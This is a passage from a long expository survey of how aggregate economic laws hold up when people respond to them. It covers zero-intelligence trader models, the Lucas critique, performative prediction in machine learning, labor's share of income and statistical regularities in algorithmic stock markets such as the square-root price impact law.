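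Cliff and Bruten then gave their traders a simple learning rule, which adjusts each trader's profit margin after watching other traders' bids and offers. Prices came much closer to those of human traders. Ladley points out that when traders have no strategy, any regularity must come from the market's rules, but that this inference is less certain once traders learn even a little.

The students' individual profits also moved slightly closer to their theoretical values from one trading day to the next, while the random programs' profits did not. But random traders sometimes match people better than the standard theory does. Under that theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, but in laboratory markets it does. When Gode and Sunder simulated such controls with random traders in 2004, they reproduced five of the seven effects that earlier researchers had attributed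 to strategy.

### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

*The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2003) extended the idea from a laboratory auction with 12 traders to data on 11 stocks traded in London. Its model has two kinds of random trader. Impatient traders buy or sell immediately at the best price available. Patient traders post an order at a random price and wait, and sometimes cancel it.

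The model relates how fast these orders arrive to market properties such as the spread, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling. Its basic logic is mostly arithmetic with units. If impatient orders remove 1,000 shares a minute, and patient orders add 500 shares a minute at each penny of price, dividing the first rate by the second gives 2 pence. This ratio sets the scale of the spread, which the model then adjusts for order size and cancellations. Stocks with many impatient traders and few patient ones should have wide spreads.

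With one free parameter, the model accounted for 96% of the variance in the spread across the 11 stocks and 76% of the variance in the speed at which prices wander. Eleven stocks make a small sample, but *Estimation of Zero Intelligence Models by L1 Data* (2015) later tested a range of such models on 54 pairs of stocks and markets and also found substantial predictive power, especially for heavily traded stocks. More complicated versions did not predict significantly better than a simple one with constant order rates.

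These are predictions about how stocks differ from one another, given their order flow. The model doesn't explain why orders arrive at the rates they do, so it could not have predicted a flood of impatient sellers, which depends on what traders know and fear. Other random-order models also get price movements wrong. In two of those that Ladley reviews, the typical distance a price moves grows with the fourth root of time, whereas in real markets over longer periods it grows with the square root. Over a period 16 times as long, a price typically moves twice as far in these models, but four times as far in real markets.

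### Why rationality is not enough

Most economists assumed that individuals pursue their goals rationally rather than trade at random, and hoped that orderly markets would follow. In the early 1970s, three of them proved that individual rationality implies very little about the market as a whole.

The result concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount on offer, at a given set of prices. If everyone is rational and has ordinary preferences, the total excess demand z(p) has three properties. It changes smoothly, without jumps. Doubling every price leaves it the same, since nothing has become relatively dearer. And its total value is zero at any prices, because everyone pays for purchases by selling something:

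p · z(p) = 0.

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that individual rationality puts essentially no restrictions on excess demand beyond these three properties. For any function that has them, however strange its shape, some economy of perfectly rational people has exactly that function as its excess demand, as long as no price gets too close to zero. The economy needs no more people than there are goods. The function may cross zero many times, giving many possible equilibrium prices, and nothing guarantees that the market will move toward any of them.

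Even when everyone in a market is fully rational, their rationality may not determine prices. Suppose a farmer owns 100 kilos of wheat, a weaver owns 100 meters of cloth, and each wants one kilo of wheat for every meter of cloth. Cloth costs $1 a meter. If wheat costs $1 a kilo, the farmer sells 50 kilos and buys 50 meters, and the weaver does the reverse, so each ends up with 50 of both. If wheat costs $3 a kilo, the farmer sells only 25 kilos and buys 75 meters. The weaver now wants to buy exactly 25 kilos, so the market clears at $3 just as it did at $1, and it would clear at any other positive price too.

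A higher wheat price makes the farmer richer, and a richer farmer keeps more wheat. When price changes redistribute income among people with different tastes, total demand can change in ways that no sensible individual's demand would.

One popular way to avoid modeling each mind was to treat the whole economy as a single rational person, the representative agent. Chater and MacKay recount in *Thermal Macroeconomics* (2024) that economists turned to models of this kind after the Lucas critique, at first using one such agent for each type of household or firm. Central banks have relied on these models for nearly half a century, though newer versions allow households to differ in wealth.

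Alan Kirman attacked the representative agent in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). Given the results of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu, he saw no good reason to expect a crowd of rational people to act like one rational person. Even if the crowd did so today, it might respond to a new policy differently than the representative agent would. Suppose half of all households spend 90% of any extra income and the other half spend 10%. A representative household would spend $500 of a $1,000 government payment, but a household of the first kind would spend $900. Kirman also described cases in which the representative agent prefers one situation to another while every person it stands for prefers the reverse, so it can be a poor guide to people's welfare.

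### Regularity from differences

The theorem allows any mix of incomes and tastes, including mixes that no real population would have. In *On the "Law of Demand"* (1983), Werner Hildenbrand instead looked for facts about the distribution of incomes that would make market demand well behaved even when some individuals' demand is not.

For one good, a price rise affects a buyer who purchases an amount x out of income w in two ways:

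∂x/∂p = s − x ∂x/∂w.

The term s is the effect of the good becoming relatively dearer, which for a rational buyer is never positive. The second term is the effect of becoming poorer. It can push purchases up if the good is something that people buy more of when they have less money, such as cheap potatoes. Hildenbrand's question was whether this can happen on average over the whole population. If ρ(w) is the density of people at income w, and ρ falls to zero at the highest incomes, integration by parts gives

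∫ x (∂x/∂w) ρ dw = −½ ∫ x² ρ′ dw.

When the density never rises with income, ρ′ is never positive, so the right-hand side can't be negative and market demand slopes down. Intuitively, people with no income buy no potatoes, so purchases have to rise with income before they can fall. If there are at least as many people on the rising part as on the falling part at each level of purchases, the rises at least offset the falls.

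Here the regularity comes from differences between people, which a representative agent would hide. But the proof assumes that everyone has the same tastes, or that the mix of tastes is the same at every income level. It also treats incomes as fixed when prices change, so it doesn't help with the farmer and the weaver. And in most countries the number of people at each income level first rises and then falls, which violates the proof's condition on the income distribution. Hildenbrand later replaced that condition with a weaker one, that households' purchases become more spread out as income rises, and found support for it in British and French surveys of household spending. His answer to the theorem therefore depends on an observed fact about populations, which could differ elsewhere or change over time.

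### Economics as thermodynamics

Chater and MacKay propose leaving individuals out altogether. They derive an economic counterpart of entropy from axioms about whole economies, modeled on an axiomatic treatment of heat. Money takes the place of energy. Each state of an economy, meaning its total amounts of money and goods, has an "economic entropy" S, and when economies come into contact, their total entropy can't decrease. Paul Samuelson, who had borrowed mathematics from thermodynamics for his own economics, ridiculed attempts to find such a counterpart.

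In the simplest case, with N agents, an amount of money M and an amount G of one good, the entropy is

S = N (η log(M/N) + α log(G/N)),

where η and α reflect how strongly the agents are drawn to money and to the good. The economic temperature is M/ηN, and it is high where an extra dollar adds little. The price of the good is (α/η)(M/G), so doubling the money doubles the price.

Suppose two economies have equal numbers of agents. In the first, η is 3 and each agent has an average of $100, for a temperature of about 33. In the second, η is 1 and each agent has an average of $50, for a temperature of 50. If only money can pass between them, it flows from the second economy to the first, because the second is hotter, even though it is poorer. The flow stops when both temperatures reach 37.5, with averages of $112.50 in the first economy and $37.50 in the second.

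For more complicated agents, nobody can derive the formula, but the entropy may still be measurable. *Tests of thermal macroeconomic theory on simulated micro-economies* (2024) began checking the theory on simulated economies, and Luo and colleagues carried out the full measurement in 2026. Their agents meet in pairs, pool what they own and divide it again at random, with the odds favoring divisions that both like. The researchers connected this economy to a second one that had a known formula and used the second as a thermometer. They then changed the amounts of goods in small steps and added up the resulting changes in entropy.

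If entropy is a property of the economy's state, the total shouldn't depend on the order of the steps, just as the height of a hilltop doesn't depend on the path up. Luo and colleagues tested this with agents who could have too much of a good, agents who refused to trade outside a certain price range, and agents who compared their possessions with their neighbors'. In each case, the squared mismatch between different orders was less than 0.002% of the total squared variation. Where they could calculate the entropy independently, the measurements agreed well with it.

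In the examples Luo and colleagues studied, the entropy also did not depend on who traded with whom, as long as some chain of trades connected everyone. Among the shopping agents who copied one another's purchases, however, the pattern of connections changed the sales. Luo and colleagues concede that their choice of examples may partly explain why so many of the entropy functions looked alike. For the harder cases, they have so far shown that an entropy exists and has the predicted curvature, and have left the theory's other predictions for later work.

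Chater and MacKay argue that their approach can predict the effects of interventions, as thermodynamics predicts the effects of compressing a gas. But a gas keeps the same entropy function when compressed, whereas an economy would do so only if its members kept trading by the same rules, as the simulated agents always did.

The theory so far applies only to exchange economies, in which people trade a fixed stock of durable goods and money, with no production, consumption, labor or finance. A large economy must also behave like a scaled-up small one, which rules out the influence of a few giant companies. Luo and colleagues doubt that any real economy fits this description exactly, though the trading around an exchange may come close. To measure a real economy's entropy, somebody would have to add or remove money and goods and wait for trading to settle before conditions changed again. Luo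 and colleagues have not yet tested an economy in which agents herd into the same choice, and such an economy may not have an entropy.

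## What happens to an aggregate law when people respond to it?

Luo and colleagues' simulated traders followed the same rules no matter how much money or how many goods the researchers added, but real people often change their habits when a government changes its policy. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this undermined how economists were advising governments.

### The Lucas critique

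The large economic models of the time had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here yₜ describes the economy in period t, xₜ includes whatever the government controls, such as tax rates, and εₜ is a random shock. Economists used past data to estimate θ, which might include the share of extra income that households spend. They then compared policies by changing x in the model while holding θ fixed. But θ summarizes people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy can change those expectations and therefore θ.

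Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but he pointed out that forecasters achieved this partly by ignoring their own theory. When an equation missed in the same direction several times in a row, they shifted it by the average error. Such corrections can keep next quarter's forecast accurate while θ drifts, but they don't show where θ will go under a new policy. A good forecasting record was therefore no evidence that a model could compare policies.

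One of his examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and its owner could earn 14% by investing the money elsewhere. Using the machine for a year costs $14 in lost earnings and $15 in lost value, or $29 in total. A permanent 10% credit makes every machine 10% cheaper, now and later, so the yearly cost falls to $26.10. If the credit lasts only one year, the company pays $90 for a machine that will be worth $85 once new ones cost $100 again. The yearly cost then falls to $17.60, a saving almost four times as large as under the permanent credit.

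Existing estimates treated every credit as permanent. Using the same two percentages, Lucas considered a credit that companies know will come and go, typically staying off for five years and on for one. Switching it on would increase the amount of equipment that companies want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, though he expected a more realistic model to give a somewhat smaller figure.

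### A trade-off that disappears

The most famous case is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In a made-up country, unemployment u depends on how far inflation π exceeds the rate people expected, πᵉ:

u = 5 − ½(π − πᵉ),

with everything in percent. When prices rise faster than expected, companies mistake the higher price of their own product for stronger demand, and hire. For decades, inflation varies between 0% and 4% and everyone expects 2%. Unemployment is 6% in years with no inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. Economists who plot the data find a stable trade-off, u = 6 − ½π. They have no way to see that expectations matter, because expectations have never changed.

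A new government wants 3% unemployment, so it follows the economists' formula and raises inflation to 6%. Each year, people move the inflation they expect halfway toward the inflation they just experienced.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment from the old formula | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
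| 3 | 6% | 5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 5.5% | 3% | 4.75% |
| Eventually | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The country ends up with the same unemployment as before and three times the inflation. To hold unemployment at 3%, the government would have to keep inflation four points above expectations, which would require 6% in the first year, 8% in the second, 10% in the third and so on. If it went back to 2% inflation once people expected 6%, unemployment would jump to 7%.

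In Lucas's own version, the slope of the trade-off can change too. Sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level, so they have to guess how much of a surprise increase is specific to their product. The best guess is a share

w = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ is the typical size of price movements in a single market and σ is the typical size of surprises in the general price level. If τ is 2% and σ is 1%, sellers treat 80% of a surprise as real extra demand. If erratic policy raises σ to 4%, they treat only 20% of it that way, and the same surprise increases output by a quarter as much.

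Lucas thought economists could still evaluate a policy that followed a rule the public understood, such as a tax credit that switches on in every recession, because they could predict how people would respond. But he saw no prospect of predicting the response to a series of unannounced, improvised decisions.

### Targets and public forecasts

Two other problems resemble the Lucas critique but work differently. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when an authority uses them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose emergency room patients with short waits recover better, and a health ministry starts fining hospitals for waits of over four hours. Some hospitals respond by leaving patients in the ambulance outside until a doctor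 is free. The recorded waits get shorter, but patients wait as long as before. The Phillips curve, by contrast, failed even though the government raised actual inflation and not just the recorded figure.

A forecast can change the outcome even when nobody sets a target or adopts a new policy. Traders who act on a published price pattern can eliminate it, and people who see an alarming epidemic forecast may stay home. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself.

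In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast need not prove wrong because people respond to it. Let R(f) be the outcome when a forecaster publishes f. The forecast comes true if R(f) = f. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0% and 100%, and R has no jumps, at least one such forecast must exist. Suppose the share of commuters who drive over a bridge is 90% minus half the forecast share. If the forecast were 90%, only 45% would drive, but a forecast of 60% would be correct.

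Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, went further by showing how to find such forecasts efficiently from data, even if R has jumps, provided the forecaster may randomize. These forecasts are calibrated, meaning for example that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. He also proved that calibrated forecasts can be as inaccurate as possible. Suppose a bank's chance of failing always equals the chance a forecaster publishes. A forecaster who gives every bank a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated, but half the banks will fail, whereas a forecast of 0% would be just as well calibrated and no banks would fail.

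### Models that retrain on their own effects

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. A trained model typically makes a separate prediction about each person rather than one public forecast. If a bank uses a model to judge loan applications, applicants may change what they report. The bank then retrains the model on the new applications, and applicants adjust again.

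A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives the same model back. Let D(θ) be the data that appear when model θ is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) the penalty for the model's error on an example z. A stable model θ* satisfies

θ* = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ*)} ℓ(z; θ),

which means that no other model has a smaller average penalty on the data that θ* helped create. Another model might still do better on the data that it would create. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

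Repeated retraining converges when people respond weakly enough that each update to the model is smaller than the one before. Perdomo and colleagues proved this under three conditions. The penalty must curve upward around its minimum by at least γ, its slope must change by at most β per unit of change in the data, and the data must shift by at most ε per unit of change in the model. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if this number is below 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee is lost if any of the conditions fails.

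*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) illustrates the process with a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. Suppose a video's quality alone would earn it 6 minutes, and each predicted minute adds 0.4 minutes through promotion. Starting from zero, the predictions go to 6, 8.4, 9.36 and so on, approaching 10. A prediction of 10 is correct, but only because promotion adds 4 minutes.

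If each predicted minute added 1.2 minutes instead, the predictions would grow without limit, from 6 to 13.2 to 21.8 and so on. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth, however strong the positive feedback is. With a penalty that halves every prediction, the example settles at 7.5 minutes. A video of twice the quality would settle at 15, so the predictions preserve the videos' relative quality. But the predictions would still be inaccurate after settling, because visitors would watch the first video for 15 minutes, twice as long as predicted.

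These results assume that people keep responding in the same way. Hardt also considers responses that change over time. If the feedback stays weak enough, the model's starting point stops mattering, but the predictions may never settle because the target keeps moving.

When a population responds abruptly to predictions, there may be no stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above ½ and 1 otherwise. A model that retrains on the latest outcome predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 forever and is always wrong. Farina and Perdomo instead choose randomly among the models produced by a learning method that performs nearly as well over time as the best single model. They proved that the resulting mixture is close to stable however the population responds. In this example, refitting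 to the whole history is such a method, but its predictions approach ½, so the mixture predicts only that the two outcomes are about equally likely.

Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. If each round halves the distance to the stable model, seven rounds remove 99% of it. If each round removes only 5% of the remaining distance, the same reduction takes 90 rounds, and the population may have changed by then. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the strength of the feedback also determines whether a model can give valid uncertainty ranges for its predictions.

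### How much do estimated relationships move?

The Lucas critique is logically sound, but economists can't use it to predict how far θ will move. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a major citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence that the problem mattered empirically. Many of the relevant studies tested for "super-exogeneity", meaning that an estimated relationship holds steady when the behavior of the policy variable changes. The estimated relationship for British money demand passed this test. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) pooled the published results and found that support for the critique disappeared once questionable models were discounted.

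Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied the super-exogeneity test to a simulated economy in which policy changes substantially altered people's behavior. With samples as small as those economists usually have, the test could not detect the change. Passing it was therefore weak evidence of stability.

*Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) compares two kinds of model on US data from 1966 to 1997. Backward-looking models, the kind Lucas criticized, predict inflation and output from past values. Forward-looking models derive them from the behavior of people who plan ahead and make the best forecasts they can. The paper tests whether the models' parameters shifted in 1979, 1982 and 1987, when the Federal Reserve changed its procedures or its chair.

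If the backward-looking model's parameters had been constant, apparent shifts as large as those observed would have occurred by chance about 19% of the time. That probability was about 1% for a forward-looking model with persistent shocks and practically zero for a simpler forward-looking model. So the models built to withstand the Lucas critique were less stable. But when Estrella and Fuhrer let the data pick the date of a single break, the backward-looking model also failed, with a probability of about 2%.

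They also fitted the backward-looking model to data up to 1979 and used it to predict the following 18 years. Its predictions of inflation and output correlated with the actual figures at more than 0.9. But each prediction was for only one quarter ahead and used the latest data, and Lucas had already granted that such models were good at short-term forecasting.

*The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) identifies another weakness in the tests. When the Federal Reserve became tougher on inflation around 1980, the economy also became less volatile, so the models' errors got smaller. Standard tests assume that the typical error stays the same size after a change, and in simulations this assumption made them miss real shifts in behavior. After correcting for the change in error size, the paper found that the critique mattered in US data as well.

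Their simulated economy was a forward-looking model of the kind that did badly in Estrella and Fuhrer's tests, so it can't show how strongly real people react. Together with Lindé's result, though, it makes the earlier reassurance hard to rely on. The safest conclusion is that old relationships can be good enough for forecasts a few months ahead, but that their stability through past policy changes is weak evidence that they will hold through larger or unfamiliar ones. Estrella and Fuhrer make the same caveat about their own tests.

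### Deep parameters

The usual remedy is to build models on microfoundations, because policy supposedly doesn't change people's goals and constraints. Economists call the numbers that describe them "deep" parameters.

Suppose a household spends 90% of what it considers its lasting income. If its salary rises permanently by $1,000 a year, it spends $900 more each year. If it receives $1,000 once and can earn 5% on savings, its lasting income rises by $50 a year and its yearly spending by $45. An economist who had seen only raises would greatly overestimate the effect of a one-time government payment, while one who knew the household's rule could predict both responses from the same 90%. Lucas used a model of this type, developed by Milton Friedman, to show how the remedy could work.

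But the 90% may change too, for instance if the population ages or borrowing becomes easier. Estrella and Fuhrer note that a forward-looking model can also misdescribe what people want, what limits them or how they form expectations. Any of these mistakes could make its "deep" parameters change when policy changes.

Policymakers also have goals and constraints. If the public can anticipate why a government would change its rules, the change is neither external to the economy nor unexpected. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon applied the critique's logic to Lucas's own method. Grossman proposes modeling the policymakers' choices too, which should improve forecasts but leaves less room to ask what would happen if the government simply chose differently.

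### Labor's share of income

A number that economists long treated as nearly constant has moved a great deal without any single policy behind it. Labor's share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Nicholas Kaldor listed its steadiness among the basic facts of economic growth in the mid-twentieth century, and many models assume it through the formula

Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

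where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the level of technology. If companies pay workers what an extra hour of work adds to output, labor receives a share of 1 − α, however much capital there is. With α = 0.36, workers get 64%.

In the United States, the labor share stayed between 60% and 65% after World War II and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr (covered in EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The latest official figure is 52.8%, for the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). An economist who had assumed a constant share since 2000 would now overstate workers' income by about a fifth.

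A different measure counts only employees' pay and benefits, but covers the whole economy. It was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) attributes the figure to the Commerce Department and adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

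The cause is disputed. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalization and weaker unions. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, emphasizes how much workers' bargaining position has worsened in the past five years. Automation could raise α itself, while weaker bargaining could let companies pay less than an extra hour of work is worth.

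Either change would produce the same falling line on a chart, but their policy implications differ. Stronger unions might restore some of workers' share if they have lost bargaining power, but if machines are replacing them, higher wages could give companies a reason to automate faster.

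## Did the statistical regularities of financial markets survive algorithmic trading?

Stock markets offer a rare chance to see what happens to aggregate laws when the components change. In the mid-1990s, people still handled much of the trading in US shares. Two decades later, programs handled nearly every step, from placing an order to matching it with another. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median time between trades for the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average averaged 23.1 seconds in 1993–1998. By 2018–2019 it averaged 694 microseconds, about 33,000 times shorter.

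This natural experiment has no control group. Over the same period, US exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions, regulators required trades to go automatically to the best available price, and trading spread across 13 exchanges and hundreds of smaller venues, so algorithms may not be the reason if a regularity changed. But a regularity that held through all of these changes is probably robust.

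### Cont's eleven patterns

In 2001 Rama Cont published a list of 11 "stylized facts", statistical patterns that researchers had found across many markets and periods. The list covers returns, which are percentage changes in price, and volatility, the typical size of those changes. People who build simulated markets often use it to check whether their results look realistic. But Cont compiled the list from separate studies, and no single asset had been shown to display all 11 patterns.

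Ratliff-Crain and colleagues tested every item on the same 30 Dow stocks, using all reported trades from October 2018 to March 2019. They measured returns over fixed time intervals, such as one minute, and from trade to trade. They also simulated 100 price histories with random, bell-curve returns to see what chance alone would produce. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, ran their own tests on a wider set of assets, including commodities, bonds, currencies, stock indexes and two cryptocurrencies.

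| Pattern | Ratliff-Crain and colleagues | Safari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Past returns barely predict later returns, except over a few minutes | Yes | Yes, except in cryptocurrencies |
| Extreme returns are much more common than under a bell curve | Yes | Yes |
| Large falls are bigger than large rises (gain/loss asymmetry) | No support | Yes |
| Returns over longer periods look more like a bell curve | Yes | Apparently, but long periods leave few extreme returns to observe |
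| Volatility comes in irregular bursts | Yes | Probably, but no standard test exists |
| Volatile periods cluster together | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme returns remain common after adjusting for volatile periods | Yes | Yes |
| The correlation between the sizes of returns fades slowly over time | Yes | Yes |
| Volatility rises after prices fall (the leverage effect) | No support | Mixed |
| Volume is high when volatility is high | Yes by the clock, no from trade to trade | Yes |
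| Volatility over long intervals predicts volatility over short ones better than the reverse (asymmetry in timescales) | No support | Yes |

Some of the eight patterns that held for the Dow stocks were very strong. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues measured kurtosis, which reflects how common extreme values are, on a scale where a bell curve has a value of zero. For one-minute returns, it ranged from 10 to more than 1,000. The size of a one-minute return was still correlated with the sizes of returns more than 100 minutes later for most of the stocks, whereas the correlation between the returns themselves was hard to tell from random noise after about eight minutes.

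The study can't show that algorithms eliminated the other three patterns, because it didn't test the same stocks in earlier data. The three may never have been strong in individual stocks over such short intervals. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues cite earlier work that found one form of gain/loss asymmetry in stock indexes but not in individual stocks. They also cite a study of five-minute returns from 2000 to 2009 that found no significant leverage effect, although it did find asymmetry in timescales when it pooled 133 stocks.

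An index can have asymmetric returns even if none of its stocks does. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 30 stocks, and each falls 5% once and rises 5% once. If all the falls come on one day and the rises come on 30 different days, the index loses 5% on its worst day but gains only 0.17% on its best.

Safari and colleagues found gain/loss asymmetry and asymmetry in timescales even in minute-by-minute data on futures (contracts to trade something at a later date) from 2012 to 2022, so both patterns can exist in heavily automated markets. But the study doesn't compare markets before and after automation, and the 150 years in its title apply only to monthly prices. A change in the past 20 years would affect less than a seventh of the monthly record, and could easily go unnoticed in an average over all 150 years.

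### The square-root law of price impact

A fund that wants to buy a million shares rarely places a single order, because too few sellers are waiting at any one moment. It splits the purchase into many small orders, and the price tends to rise as it buys. Traders call the whole purchase a metaorder. According to the square-root law, a metaorder of Q shares moves the price by an average of

I = Y σ √(Q/V),

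where V is the number of shares traded in a day, σ is the daily volatility and Y is a constant not far from 1.

Suppose a share costs $100, its daily volatility is 2%, and 10 million shares are traded each day. If Y is 1, buying 100,000 shares (1% of the daily volume) raises the price by a tenth of the daily volatility, or 20 cents. Buying four times as many shares only doubles the increase, to 40 cents. *Co-impact* (2018) reports that the law works fairly well for metaorders of between 0.1% and 10% of daily volume.

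For an order of a given size, the speed of buying barely affects how far the price moves. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, compare two metaorders (large orders split into many small trades) of the same size, one making up 0.1% of the market's trading while it lasts and the other 1%. The second takes a tenth of the time, and a common type of model predicts that it will move the price about three times as far. In real markets the two have essentially the same impact.

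In the most thorough test, *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with codes that let them follow individual traders. They assumed that impact grows as Q^δ and estimated δ separately for each heavily traded stock. The square-root law predicts a δ of 0.5. Their 2,299 estimates, which count a stock twice if it traded both before and after a 2015 upgrade of the exchange's system, had a mean of 0.489 and a standard deviation of 0.071.

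To test whether the remaining differences between stocks were real, they simulated a market in which δ was exactly 0.5 and estimated it the same way. The simulated estimates also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so nearly all the variation could come from limited data. They then repeated the exercise for 1,293 individual traders and got an average of 0.493, although the estimates for single traders were much less precise.

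These results contradict two theories that derive δ from the way traders split up their purchases. Both predict that δ will differ between stocks whose metaorders have different distributions of size or length. The distributions differed in Tokyo, but δ was not correlated with them.

In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) scrambled the traders' identities in the same records and built artificial metaorders out of orders from unrelated traders. These followed the same law as real metaorders, which suggests that the law doesn't depend on a single trader having a plan or private information. "Fast" traders, who typically switched between buying and selling within a session, made up about 8% of the traders in a typical session but placed 50–60% of the volume of orders for immediate execution.

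*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimates a δ of 0.50 from US trading in Apple shares between December 2024 and August 2025. This is much weaker evidence than the Tokyo survey because it covers only one stock and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 0.66. The data also did not identify traders, so Vasaikar had to guess which orders belonged together.

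### Why a square root?

Physicists and economists still disagree about what produces the square-root law. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues, 2011) developed one explanation, which is that few people are willing to trade near the current price and more become willing as the price moves away from it. Suppose sellers would offer 10,000 shares at one cent above the current price, another 20,000 at two cents above, 30,000 at three, and so on. Raising the price by 10 cents then takes 550,000 shares, and raising it by 20 cents takes 2.1 million. Moving the price twice as far requires almost four times as many shares, so the price change grows roughly with the square root of the number of shares bought.

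Like the zero-intelligence models, this account assumes very little about what traders know or want, so it would make sense for the law to survive a change of traders. In the detailed version of the theory, very small orders have an impact proportional to their size, and the square root applies only above a certain volume. But Maitrier and colleagues point out that the observed switch happens at a volume about 300 times smaller than predicted.

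Another theory starts from the fact that price changes are nearly unpredictable. Bonart recently derived the square-root law from this fact and some further assumptions, chiefly that the market adjusts to each participant's regular stream of metaorders until the stream leaves no predictable trace in prices. Bouchaud and colleagues reply that the unpredictability of prices determines how widely the impact of metaorders varies, but not the average impact, which the law describes. They also doubt that a market could recognize one participant's anonymous orders well enough to adjust in this way. Without an agreed mechanism, it is hard to know which changes in market conditions would make the law fail.

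### Before and after automation

The square-root law is much better established for automated markets than for earlier ones. According to Tóth and colleagues, researchers had reported similar results since the mid-1990s, when professional market makers still supplied much of the liquidity, but their estimates of the exponent δ ranged from 0.4 to 0.7. In *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (2005), Almgren, Thum and colleagues analyzed orders from Citigroup's US trading desks and rejected the square root in favor of a power of 3/5.

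Several reviews state more confidently that the law has stayed the same. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) cites agreement between studies of data from before 2004 and studies of data from after 2007. *Market Impact* (2022) concludes that neither high-frequency trading nor new regulation affected the law. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) reports that the law held very precisely in the Bitcoin market of 2013, where market makers competed much less.

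But none of these studies measures one market with one method before and after automation. The early estimates are too scattered to rule out, for example, a fall in δ from 0.6 to 0.5, which would mean that quadrupling an order once multiplied its impact by 2.3 and now multiplies it by 2. The evidence supports a roughly square-root law in both periods, but an exponent of almost exactly one half only in the recent one.

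The constant Y averaged 0.84 across stocks in Tokyo, and Sato and Kanazawa leave open whether it changes when an exchange changes its rules. The law resembles the physics of critical points, where very different fluids share an exponent but not a critical temperature. A fund needs both the exponent and Y to know what its next purchase will cost.

### Are markets more self-exciting?

Traders react to news, but they also react to each other's trades. If algorithms react faster and more often, they might increase the share of price changes that other price changes trigger. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure this share with a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists use for earthquakes and aftershocks. The rate of price changes at time t is

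λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

where μ is a background rate attributed to outside events, the sum runs over earlier price changes at times tᵢ, and φ describes how strongly each of them raises the current rate. Adding up φ over all later times gives the branching ratio n, the average number of further changes that each change triggers directly.

Each outside event leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) price changes, including the first. If n is 0.3, that is about 1.4 changes. If n is 0.9, it is 10, nine of which are triggered by earlier changes. As n approaches 1, almost all price changes are triggered by earlier ones.

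Filimonov and Sornette applied the model to futures on the S&P 500 stock index. They estimated that outside information caused 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007 on, which means n more than doubled. They inferred these shares entirely from the timing of price changes, without any data on news.

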